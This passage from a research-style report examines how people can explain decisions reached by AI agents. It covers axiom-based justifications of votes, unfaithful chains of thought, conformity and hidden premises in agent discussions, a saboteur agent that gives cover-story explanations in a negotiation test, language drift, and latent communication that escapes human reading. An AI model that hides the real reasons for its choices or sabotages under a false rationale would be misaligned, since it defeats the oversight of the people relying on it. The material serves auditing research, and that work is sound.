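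*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) treats a decision as a combination of the preferences, the rule and the outcome. It calls naming a rule that was not used "counterfactual deception", because this implies something false about what would have happened if people had voted differently. For example, suppose a group elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. This year there is no Condorcet winner, and the chair tells a member that the group used the Borda rule. The false statement makes no difference to whether she should accept the decision if she only wants the Borda winner to win, but it misleads her about something she cares about if she insists that the group always follow the Borda rule.

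A more ambitious reply makes the principles part of the procedure. Boixel and Endriss describe a research centre that cannot agree on a voting rule, so its members rank axioms by how convincing they find them. For each decision, they choose the outcome that the best set of axioms can justify, so the justification is also the reason the outcome was chosen. Agents could do the same if their principals agreed on the ranking beforehand and a program applied it, instead of the agents doing so through discussion.

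An account that justifies a decision by an axiom still has to describe the whole procedure. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that a procedure may violate two axioms as a whole if it uses one for some profiles and the other for the rest. An account that mentions only the axiom behind one decision could therefore mislead people about later ones.

### Who chooses the axioms

More seriously, someone who wants a particular outcome can look for axioms that support it. Suppose three voters rank *a, b, c* and two rank *b, c, a*. Three of the five prefer *a* to each of the others, so the Condorcet principle picks *a*. The Borda rule instead picks *b*, which gets 7 points to *a*'s 6, and Cailloux and Endriss's algorithm can prove from its own axioms that *b* should win.

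Neither side has a decisive argument. Cailloux and Endriss show how a defender of the Borda rule could respond with an example that has 101 voters and nine options, based on an argument by Peter Fishburn. One option beats every other by 51 votes to 50, but no voter ranks it first and 19 rank it last. Another option is ranked first by 50 voters and never lower than fifth. Many people would choose this second option, but the Condorcet principle rules it out.

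Small changes to the axioms can lead to a different winner. *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) characterises the Baldwin and Nanson rules, which repeatedly remove options with low Borda scores and always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. The axioms are closely comparable to those that the economist Peyton Young used in 1974 to characterise the Borda rule. With the five voters above, both rules remove *c* and then elect *a* by three votes to two, while the Borda rule elects *b*.

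In the Burlington election, the winner depended on the voting rule. Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes. Bob Kiss won under the city's rule, instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice. Andy Montroll was both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The explanation by Peters and colleagues therefore justifies electing Montroll, although he lost the election.

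Boixel and Endriss offer a partial answer by proving that the same set of axioms can never justify two different outcomes for one profile. Their definition of a justification requires that some voting rule satisfy the axioms, and if the axioms justified two outcomes, that rule would have to return both at once. Anyone who wants a different outcome must therefore openly change the axioms. Their small experiment also showed less room for manipulation than one might expect. For the 204 profiles with a Condorcet winner, no selection from their seven axioms justified any other result.

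However, this depends on which seven axioms are on the list. The hospital's rankings are among those 204 profiles, so the pharmacist can't justify the trial from the list. She could if the list included a principle that favours compromise, as the veto rule does. The best protection is probably to agree on the list before anyone knows the rankings, then have the program search for justifications of the rival outcomes too and publish whatever it finds. Fallbacks in negotiations need the same care. If the hospital's agent reported that it could get 5 points elsewhere, P, the hospital's favourite contract, would have a larger product than Q (14 against 12), and the axioms would support P because of an unverified number.

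Personalised justifications make the problem worse. A program could justify the outcome to each person using the axioms she likes. Abramowitz and Mattei show that such justifications can contradict each other about which rule was used, and that people may discover this only if they compare their justifications or can inspect the rule.

### Agreements in free text

Like the methods that compare costs, these methods need input that agents in a free-text discussion may never produce, in this case rankings, approvals or scores. Abramowitz and Mattei allow preferences and outcomes of any form in their framework, including statements in ordinary language, but leave open how to interpret such statements as axioms.

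The simplest way to learn the agents' preferences is to ask for them. Boixel and Endriss imagine colleagues who find voting too crude and prefer to talk until they agree, but who hold occasional straw polls. After each poll, a program reports which proposals the group could justify and from which axioms, and the colleagues take this into account as they continue. Language-model agents could easily rank the current proposals after every round. Recording these rankings would also make it possible to compare the first with the last and see which agents had changed their minds. Approving proposals is even easier for agents than ranking them, and price systems need only approvals.

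If nobody took a poll, a program could try to predict the rankings. Peters and colleagues describe an approach called virtual democracy, in which a system learns a model of each person's preferences and applies a voting rule to the predictions. Developers of such systems often use the Borda rule, partly because it is robust to prediction errors. A language model could similarly infer each agent's ranking from the transcript. Any error in those rankings would carry over into the proof, as it does into a cost comparison when a model converts messages into points.

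Discussions also create new options. If finance offers in the last round to pay for a refrigerator, no earlier ranking includes that offer. The agents can rank the final list, but by then they have already agreed, and an agent that has just given in may put the agreed option first. The decision would then look unanimous, and the axioms would justify it.

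## Whether the transcript shows why the agents agreed

A final vote looks the same whether an agent was persuaded or just gave in, so people would naturally read the agents' messages to find out which happened. Suppose the pharmacy's agent first objects to the new syringes because the pharmacy's cold room is full. After reading the other agents' messages, it replies that the supplier's delivery record outweighs the storage problem and agrees to sign. To the pharmacist, this reply seems to explain why the agent agreed.

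Reading a transcript this way rests on five assumptions:

- The reasons an agent writes down are the ones that produced its answer.
- An agent that changes its answer does so because of the reasons it then gives.
- An agent that announces its agreement has dropped the view it held before.
- The facts that matter are still in the discussion when the agents settle.
- Nothing outside the messages had much influence.

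Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on all of them, and none holds reliably.

### What a single model leaves out

Reasoning models write a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the text, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly. An unfaithful text can look plausible even though it isn't the computation that produced the answer. One test of faithfulness is to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

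Another test is to plant a hint, such as a remark that an authority favours one option, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues, who found that hints systematically influenced models that never mentioned them. Reasoning models mention such hints more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But the rate depends on the kind of hint, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic that found rates as low as 25% for some kinds.

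*Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares the working texts of openly available reasoning models with their answers to the user. In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Agents in a discussion often exchange only their answers, so a transcript of their messages may be less complete than their working texts. A hospital that wants to explain decisions later has good reason to store the working texts as well.

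### Answers settled before the reasons are written

In a discussion, the other agents' messages act as a very strong hint. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied how reading these messages affects an agent. Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and harmful requests. Agents may also change their answers just because they think again, so the researchers ran a control called reflection, with the same questions and number of rounds but without the other agents' messages.

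They then looked at the cases in which an agent had changed its answer. They went back to the point where it had read the messages but had not yet written anything, and forced it to choose an option. The table gives the share of changed answers that the agent already chose at that point:

| Model | After reading other agents | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion weights) | 65.4% | 22.3% |
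| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the changes that followed a discussion, the agent would have given its new answer even without writing reasons for it. The pharmacy's agent may likewise have been ready to sign before it wrote anything about deliveries.

In the remaining cases, the early choice differed from the final answer, so the written reasoning may have changed the answer. Early choices can also shift. When researchers inserted text before Qwen's forced answer, neutral filler changed little, but reasoning about an unrelated question cut the gap between discussion and reflection from 43 percentage points to less than 5.

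The cause may still be in the transcript, in a message the agent received rather than one it wrote. Batra and colleagues edited the messages that an agent received and measured the odds that it would adopt the other agent's answer instead of keeping its own. On Qwen, a message with only the answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and one with only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. So to learn why the pharmacy's agent changed its position, the pharmacist should look more closely at the messages the agent had just read than at the one it wrote next. This comparison doesn't show whether agents respond to the quality of an argument or just to its presence.

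Labels also affected which answer the agents favoured. When the researchers presented another agent's unchanged response as the reading agent's own earlier response, the odds in favour of its answer rose by a factor of 2.1 on Qwen and 3.7 on Gemma. Describing the other agent as having a strong track record instead of a poor one raised them by a factor of 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Calling it a professor instead of a member of the public made almost no difference on Qwen and Llama. If the hospital's instructions describe finance's agent as reliable, that description could be part of the reason the others agreed, and the pharmacist would need to see the instructions to know.

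### Three agents in agreement, or one opinion repeated

Batra and colleagues found that when three agents agree after discussion, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Compared with a simple majority vote taken beforehand, discussion raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points on Llama. Compared with reflection, it made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama.

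The researchers express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters,

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the three agents count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. The researchers ran longer discussions of twelve rounds and looked at questions on which the agents had disagreed at the start. By the end, the three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

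Groups that began with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. The arguments may still have had an effect, since the majority may have had the better ones. But the first-round answers predict the result quite well, so an explanation that leaves them out omits something important.

These results come from small models because some of the experiments required access to the weights. Larger models may behave differently. The forced-answer test also needs a list of options, which a contract negotiation usually doesn't have. A hospital could still run a version of the test by having each agent accept or reject the current draft before writing its message.

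### Giving in without dropping the premise

An agent that changes its answer may still be working from its old view. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that take two steps to answer. For example, an agent has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", it must first identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted agents then claim that the answer is Rome, and the agent answers again.

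As it does so, the researchers examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes text. A technique called the Jacobian lens translates the activations in the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. The researchers check how often the premise, here "Spain", is among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then subtract the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the premise appears no more often than the unrelated place, and 1 is the maximum.

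The agent might simply be inferring Spain from its own earlier answer, which is still in the conversation. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with that answer hidden:

| Model | Gave in (answer visible) | Premise score (visible) | Gave in (answer hidden) | Premise score (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
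| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The premise scores cover only agents that gave in to the majority. When the earlier answer was hidden, agents on all four models gave the majority's answer while still representing the premise of the correct answer. They must have worked out that premise again from the question.

The small Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't, though the other agents made the same claims in both versions. Whether the group agrees can thus depend on what each agent sees. An explanation of the agreement would need to include what each agent could see, even if a designer might regard that as a technicality.

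The researchers also strengthened the representation of the premise inside agents that had given in. At the best setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases on the small Qwen model and 19% on the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated place. It had no such effect on Gemma or Llama. So the Qwen agents had kept a premise they could still use, but the evidence that the Gemma and Llama agents had done so is weaker.

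It would go too far to conclude that the agents secretly disagreed. Ni and Zou stress that representing a premise isn't the same as believing it, and several of their results limit what a readout can show:

- They first tried to read the agent's preferred answer directly, as the letter of a multiple-choice option. As a check, a coordinator told agents which letter to report. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it could not detect a difference that certainly existed.
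- When a coordinator dictated the answer in the two-step questions, the premise score fell to 0.25 on the small Qwen model and to 0.04 or less on the others. A low score therefore doesn't show that an agent was sincere, and Llama's 0.03 is no evidence of persuasion.
- If the premise has to be among the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 on the small Qwen model and to zero on the others.
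- In free discussions without a script, answers inferred from the activations were slightly less accurate in the first round than the answers the agents stated. Replacing an agent's vote with a readout would be a mistake.

Free discussions also produced few suitable cases. Only Llama had enough agents that abandoned a correct answer for another agent's wrong one. These 29 agents had a premise score of 0.20.

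A contract for syringes has no single hidden premise like "Spain", and a hospital usually can't inspect a commercial model's activations. The pharmacist can read "I agree" as a record that an agent stopped objecting, but her account shouldn't claim that the other agents persuaded it unless she has further evidence.

### Facts that disappear along the way

Even agents that agree sincerely may have lost sight of some of the facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* follows individual facts through a discussion, using 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. The method works as follows:

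1. GPT-5 splits the background of each case into short statements that someone could verify, and merges those that overlap.
2. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how people interpret or judge the case.
3. Each agent receives some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no.
4. The agents discuss the question for three rounds.
5. After each round, a language model checks which facts still appear in the agents' messages.

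Before the discussion, the agents' statements contained nearly all the critical facts. The next table shows how many of them at least one agent still mentioned in the third round, when every agent could read all the others:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The largest losses of facts, about 72%, occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news and could read only some of the other agents' messages. Gemini and Qwen lost far less, so the headline figure mostly describes one older model, but all three models lost facts in every round.

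Some loss of facts is natural, because people don't repeat everything in a discussion either. But the exchange itself seems to increase the loss. GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds about the news without reading one another lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in a full discussion. The facts that remained were also more general than those that were lost.

A fact that drops out of the discussion is still in the first messages, but an account that relies on the last ones can miss it. GPT-5 rated the facts remaining after the third round as giving a misleading picture of the case in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. An account based on the entire transcript might instead cite the full cold room as something the agents weighed, although nobody had mentioned it for two rounds. An agent can also take a fact into account without repeating it, so neither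 the first nor the last messages establish which facts influenced the decision.

To see whether this affects decisions, the researchers had a group discuss moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The group got 19.2% of these cases wrong. *The Deliberative Illusion* attributes this to the lost facts, but discussion can also change an answer in other ways, as the experiments on conformity show. The program's labels for which facts were critical are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with them only 76.7% of the time on average.

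Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better, still mentioning 59.8% of the critical facts after three rounds on news, compared with 35.7% for teams that combined three versions of GPT.

### A pull that comes from the model

If the messages don't fully explain where the agents end up, the model they run on may be part of the cause. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, the researchers also asked the model each question directly, without discussion. The group's final majority matched this direct answer in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on whose messages each agent could read. With two possible answers, chance alone would produce a match about half the time, so the model's own leaning predicts the result only moderately well. Still, it has some predictive value even though the agents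 started with different facts and assigned positions, and a reader couldn't identify this leaning from the transcript alone.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tried to infer such a leaning from how opinions move. They had three copies of a model diagnose diseases from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its five best candidates, read one other agent's list, and revised its own over five rounds. If the agents only averaged their opinions, none could become more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. But in one discussion between agents running on Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights), the agents started with nearly identical estimates, and the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, still rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

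The researchers explain this with a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion *b* that keeps pulling the agent towards it. If *x* is the agent's present probability for a diagnosis and *y* is its neighbour's, the next value is

*x* + α(*y* − *x*) + β(*b* − *x*),

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β that of the anchor. Suppose both agents are at 0.60, the anchor is 0.95 and β is 0.34, the average for Llama. The neighbour has no effect because the two agents agree, but the anchor raises the probability to about 0.72 in one round. If the neighbour moves in the same way, the next round brings it to about 0.80.

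A model with extra hidden numbers will almost always fit past data better, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two discussions of each disease and used them to predict a third. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average change. On Llama, the anchor model scored 0.44 and simple averaging scored 0.05. On Qwen3 (32 billion weights), the scores were 0.08 and 0.10, and on gpt-oss (20 billion weights) they were −0.94 and 0.13. The evidence for anchors therefore comes from one language model, on ten diseases. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge this and note that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than finding them inside the language model.

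The rising confidence may also have a more innocent explanation. Two doctors who independently think a diagnosis is 60% likely may reasonably become more confident when they learn that they agree. Copies of one model given the same symptoms have much less reason to become more confident, but they may do so anyway. Whichever explanation is right, an organisation can easily check whether the model already leaned towards an answer by putting the question to it several times without a discussion, and can add the answers to the record.

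### Estimates that stay out of the dialogue

Negotiating agents have a good reason to leave some of their reasoning out of their messages. If the hospital's agent tells a supplier the lowest price it believes the supplier would accept, it reveals how it plans to bargain. AgenticPay, the negotiation test in *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), keeps such reasoning private. Before each public message, an agent writes a private note in which it estimates the worst price the other side would accept, guesses the other side's tactics and plans a response. The software leaves this note out of the dialogue history.

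These notes affect the deals. When Liu and colleagues removed them from agents based on Qwen3-VL (32 billion weights), the average score for deal quality fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100 in negotiations between one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in markets with more participants. A transcript of the public messages would therefore omit something that helped shape the contract, even if every message were honest.

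Agents' private opinions of each other can matter even more. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects, each of which needed four votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail, and its instructions required it to give public explanations that fitted its cover story. After each negotiation, the others updated a private trust score between 0 and 1 for every participant. The public transcript contained each agent's proposals, votes and stated rationales, but not the trust scores or the private scratchpads in which the agents reasoned.

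In one scratchpad, an agent notes that a deal is worth 77 points to it, more than the 67 it would get without one. It then rejects the offer, giving little weight to the proposer's claims because its trust in the proposer is only 0.29. More generally, when offers were good enough for the voting agents, they accepted those from trusted proposers 9 to 40 percentage points more often, on average, than those from distrusted ones.

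A model also writes its scratchpad, which could be as unfaithful as any other text it writes. Changing the scores gives better evidence. Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same instructions on how to use trust but fixed every score at 0.5. In all twelve comparisons, the agents reached fewer agreements than with scores based on experience, by 3.5 to 21.5 percentage points, although only some of the differences were statistically clear. If the pharmacy's agent had voted against a supplier it distrusted, it might mention only the cold room in its public message. The hospital could find the distrust only if it had kept the private notes and scores.

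### Checking an agent's reasons against other evidence

Keeping private notes gives an investigator more to read, but she still needs a way to tell which of them are accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, propose recording three views of each decision and comparing them. They tested the idea in poker, with six language models and five simple programs as players:

- The agent's own view is a short explanation that it writes before it acts, along with its chosen action and the factors it claims to rely on.
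- Its view of the others is a set of numbers for how aggressive or willing to take risks it considers each opponent, which it updates after every hand.
- The outside view comes from auditors, which compare the explanation with the action and with facts such as the estimated chance of winning. One auditor is a program with fixed rules, and the others are language models.

The language-model auditors flagged 31% of explanations as rationalisations in the first stage of a hand, before the players had seen any shared cards, and 61 to 65% in the later stages. The rate was 38% for low-risk actions and 77% for high-risk ones. If negotiations follow the same pattern, an agent's stated reasons may be least reliable for the complicated, high-stakes decisions that people most want explained.

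The auditors flag explanations that contradict the facts of the game, seem implausible or leave out relevant beliefs. This doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense of this report, because they could flag an agent that honestly explains a bet based on misjudged chances and pass one that invents a sensible reason afterwards. The program with fixed rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests that it partly measured how risky the actions were. The audits were also less reliable in the later stages, where they would be most useful.

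The test of the agents' views of one another is more convincing because Wang and colleagues altered those views and had the agents decide again. They changed a single number, such as how aggressive an agent considered an opponent, and left everything else as it was. The agent's action changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. An agent's recorded opinion of an opponent was therefore often part of the cause of its action, whether or not its explanation mentioned that opinion.

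The hospital could do the same with its negotiations. If the agent records an estimate of the supplier's lowest price in a private note, an engineer can restore the negotiation to that point, lower the estimate and run the next step many times. If the agent then holds out for a better offer, the estimate is part of the reason for the contract's terms. If it makes the same offer as before, even a convincing note probably had little effect on the price.

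## Explaining coordination that leaves no readable messages

An engineer can test the influence of an agent's private note by changing it, but some agents coordinate without producing anything a person could read. They may have learned to work together through practice, developed their own code, or exchanged numbers from inside their neural networks. Anyone explaining their joint decision then has no argument to quote and has to rely on the agents' behaviour or try to decode what they exchanged.

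### Describing what a team has learned to do

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment, often a simulation, and receive numerical rewards, for example when they complete a task. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. It produces a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. A joint policy assigns probabilities to combinations of actions by the whole team. Five agents with six possible actions each have 7,776 combinations in a single state, and training gives each combination a probability without recording a reason for it.

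Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain such a policy by observing it:

1. A user chooses features that are either true or false of an agent, such as whether it has detected the victim of an accident.
2. A program runs the trained policy and records samples. Each sample contains the agents' states, their joint action and the states that follow.
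3. It treats all situations with the same features as one abstract state.
4. It counts how often each joint action leads from one abstract state to another and converts the counts into probabilities.

This produces a graph of the team's behaviour. In one example, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. With six features, the graph has 63 states and 577 transitions, which is too many to read, so the program looks for the most probable route from the start to the completion of all tasks. It gives each transition with probability *p* the length −log *p*. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find this route. A chart then lists only the tasks along it: the drone and one ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the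 fire.

The team may rarely follow even the most probable route. This one has eight states, so it has seven transitions. If each transition had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole route in only 21% of runs, but the chart would look the same as if the team followed it every time.

The program can also use the graph to answer questions about particular actions. For "When do these agents do this?", it computes a minimal logical formula that distinguishes the abstract states in which the agents may take the action from those in which they don't, then turns the formula into a sentence. For "Why don't they do it in this state?", it compares that state with the ones in which they do. The answer might be that two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither has detected it. For "What do they do under these conditions?", it reports the most frequent relevant action.

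A formula can fit the samples without identifying what matters. One early answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot doesn't detect the fire, or doesn't detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, and the answer omits that the drone needs a ground robot's help. Boggess and colleagues solve this by telling the program in advance which agents and features matter for each task. This filter also cut the time to answer a "when" question about a team of four rescue robots from more than an hour to 31 milliseconds. But part of the explanation then comes from people who already knew how the task works. If the robots had learned to rely on something their designers considered irrelevant, the filter would hide it.

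In a study, 116 people answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same route. They got 5.2 of 6 questions right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Many of the questions asked what the robots would do in a new situation. But correct predictions don't establish that the robots' networks responded to the features in the answer.

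### Asking for a different order

People may also object to the order in which a team does things. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer such objections. A user might ask, for example, why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first and leave the fire to robot II alone afterwards. The user lists some tasks in order, with the robots that should do each, and leaves everything else open. A program translates the list into the formula

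P>0 [◊(τ₁ ∧ ◊(τ₂ ∧ ◊ …))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the tasks, ∧ means "and", and ◊ means "eventually". The formula is true if there is any chance that the team completes τ₁ and later τ₂. A model checker, which is a program that searches the graph exhaustively, looks for a route that satisfies it. If there is one, the requested order is feasible.

If the graph has no route that fulfills the request, the samples may have missed one. The program scores each state by how much of the request the team has fulfilled by then, and drops routes that have already violated the request. It restarts the real policy from the most promising states, favoring those with few samples, and adds the resulting steps to the graph. In the experiments, it did this 10 times for up to 50 steps each. If the requested order still doesn't occur, the program explains the first task that fails, makes the smallest change that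 repairs the request, and checks again.

Suppose a user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim, then robots II and III to fight the fire. The program outputs two changes that together make the request feasible: the team must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and robot III must help robot I with the rescue.

The word "must" can mislead here. An order counts as feasible if the trained policy sometimes follows it, so robots that could physically remove the obstacle first, but had never learned to, would get the same explanation as robots whose way was blocked. An operator needs to tell these cases apart, because more training could help only in the first. Ten extra runs also can't prove that an order never occurs.

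In the user study, 88 people read why one plan had failed and judged whether another plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with explanations adapted from a method for single agents. Guessing yes or no at random would give an average of 2, so the adapted explanations probably left people unsure or misled them. The adapted explanations covered only the first failure and sometimes missed the need for cooperation. Some questions depended on that information, so the large gap mostly measures how much the missing facts mattered.

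Both methods assume a joint policy that has access to every agent's state. Agents that belong to different offices would more likely each have their own policy and see only their own surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) deals with this case. Without a common clock, the records may not show whether one agent's task came before another's. The program's explanations therefore state that a task "must" come first only where the agents' own sequences establish the order, and use "may" otherwise. In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries built this way, compared with 3.1 with separate charts of each agent. But for four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanations used "may", so the explanations were accurate but explained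 very little.

### Negotiators that drift away from English

Agents that do exchange words can change what the words mean. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by bargaining in English. Each agent had its own values for the items and couldn't see the other's. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against another agent to score more points. When both agents learned from this practice, their messages diverged from human language. The score depended only on the final deal, so any words both agents used in the same way worked as well as ordinary English. To prevent this, the researchers kept one agent fixed and regularly retrained the other on the human dialogues.

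A reader can tell from bad grammar that something is wrong, but changes in meaning are harder to notice. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, also describes how words can drift in meaning, and how agents that have adapted to each other can come to understand a message differently from a person. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives an example of agents using the word "tree" to refer to the ground. If the ward's and the pharmacy's agents had practised together for months, "urgent" might have come to mean "I will accept your next offer". A pharmacist who read their transcript would then misunderstand the negotiation, even though every sentence seemed clear.

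Researchers can counteract drift during training. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had agents communicate to solve a translation task. The training also required the agents' messages to be likely English sentences and their content to match pictures. Agents trained with both requirements communicated best, so keeping to ordinary language didn't reduce performance in this case.

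### Teams that pass hidden states

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Choosing a word discards most of this information. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a hidden state can hold about 40,000 bits and a token (a word or part of one) about 15. Several recent systems therefore let agents pass on their internal numbers directly, which researchers call latent communication.

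LatentMAS, the system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, works like this with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its latest hidden state back in as the next input. It repeats this a set number of times, typically 40 to 80.
3. It passes its key-value cache to the critic. The cache contains intermediate results from every layer of the network, which a model normally stores so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again.
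4. The critic adds this cache to its own and continues in the same way, as does the refiner. Only the solver writes an answer.

If the hospital's agents worked like this, the record would contain their decision and several large tables of numbers. The pharmacist could tell that finance's agent had sent something to the ward's agent, but not whether it was an argument about price.

### Attempts to read the messages

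An early approach, *Translating Neuralese* (2017), builds a dictionary that pairs the numerical messages agents invent in simple games with short English phrases. It finds the pairs by comparing how agents and people communicate during play. This works only where people have a phrase for what the agents are communicating.

LatentMAS has a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes a text from the same information while it passes on its hidden states as usual. In one example, a doll costs as much as three action figures, and a toy car costs $4. In the refiner's text, the price of a car is wrongly added to the price of the doll, and the solver's final answer contains the same error. The refiner's text helps to locate the mistake, although the same misreading already appears in the critic's text one step earlier. Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct in 77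 of the 80 cases with a correct final answer and contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases with a wrong one.

They conclude that the text is a reliable probe, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The solver never receives the text. An agent that misreads a question will probably show the error in both its text and its hidden states, so the two can match even if the text leaves out most of what the agent passed on. A better test would correct the suspected error in the hidden states and check whether the final answer changes.

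Other decoders try to translate the hidden states themselves. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models: one describes a hidden state *h* in a short text *z*, and the other tries to reconstruct *h* from that text. Training minimises the average of

1 − cos(AR(*z*), *h*),

where AR(*z*) is the reconstruction and the cosine is 1 if it points in exactly the same direction as *h*. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares this with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about a hidden state. An oracle's training includes no such reconstruction, and what it reports depends on the question.

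Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two models train together, so they could develop a private code just as the negotiators did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false statement. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. A revised training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details. Decoded messages can therefore suggest what to investigate, but an account shouldn't quote them as if the agents had written them.

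Researchers can also test whether a message mattered without translating it. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced messages in LatentMAS with messages about other problems from the same test. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the original messages raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on the content. With an 8-billion-weight model and 40 problems, 8.1 of the 10 points remained after the swap, and the other 1.9 were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

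The samples are small, but they give reason to be wary of explaining a result by what one agent "told" another. A message can change the outcome even if its content is irrelevant, perhaps because it gives the receiver more computation to work with. The effect of having a message and the effect of its content can also offset each other. On easier arithmetic problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 1 point overall, because having a message lowered it by 6.2 points and the relevant content raised it by 5.2.

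Du and colleagues got a clearer result on simulated household tasks. Their agent succeeded in 70.5% of familiar tasks with the right message, 62.1% with no message and 61.4% with a message from another task. However, they had trained the receiving agent to react differently to messages from other tasks, so the result shows that agents can learn to use a message's content, but it doesn't show that they normally do. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) adds that a message from a different task is unlike the messages the receiver usually gets, which may explain some of the drop.

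### Would plain language solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to require agents to communicate in plain language. The cost can be estimated from Zou and colleagues' comparison of text and hidden states in teams that ran on the same model with 14 billion weights:

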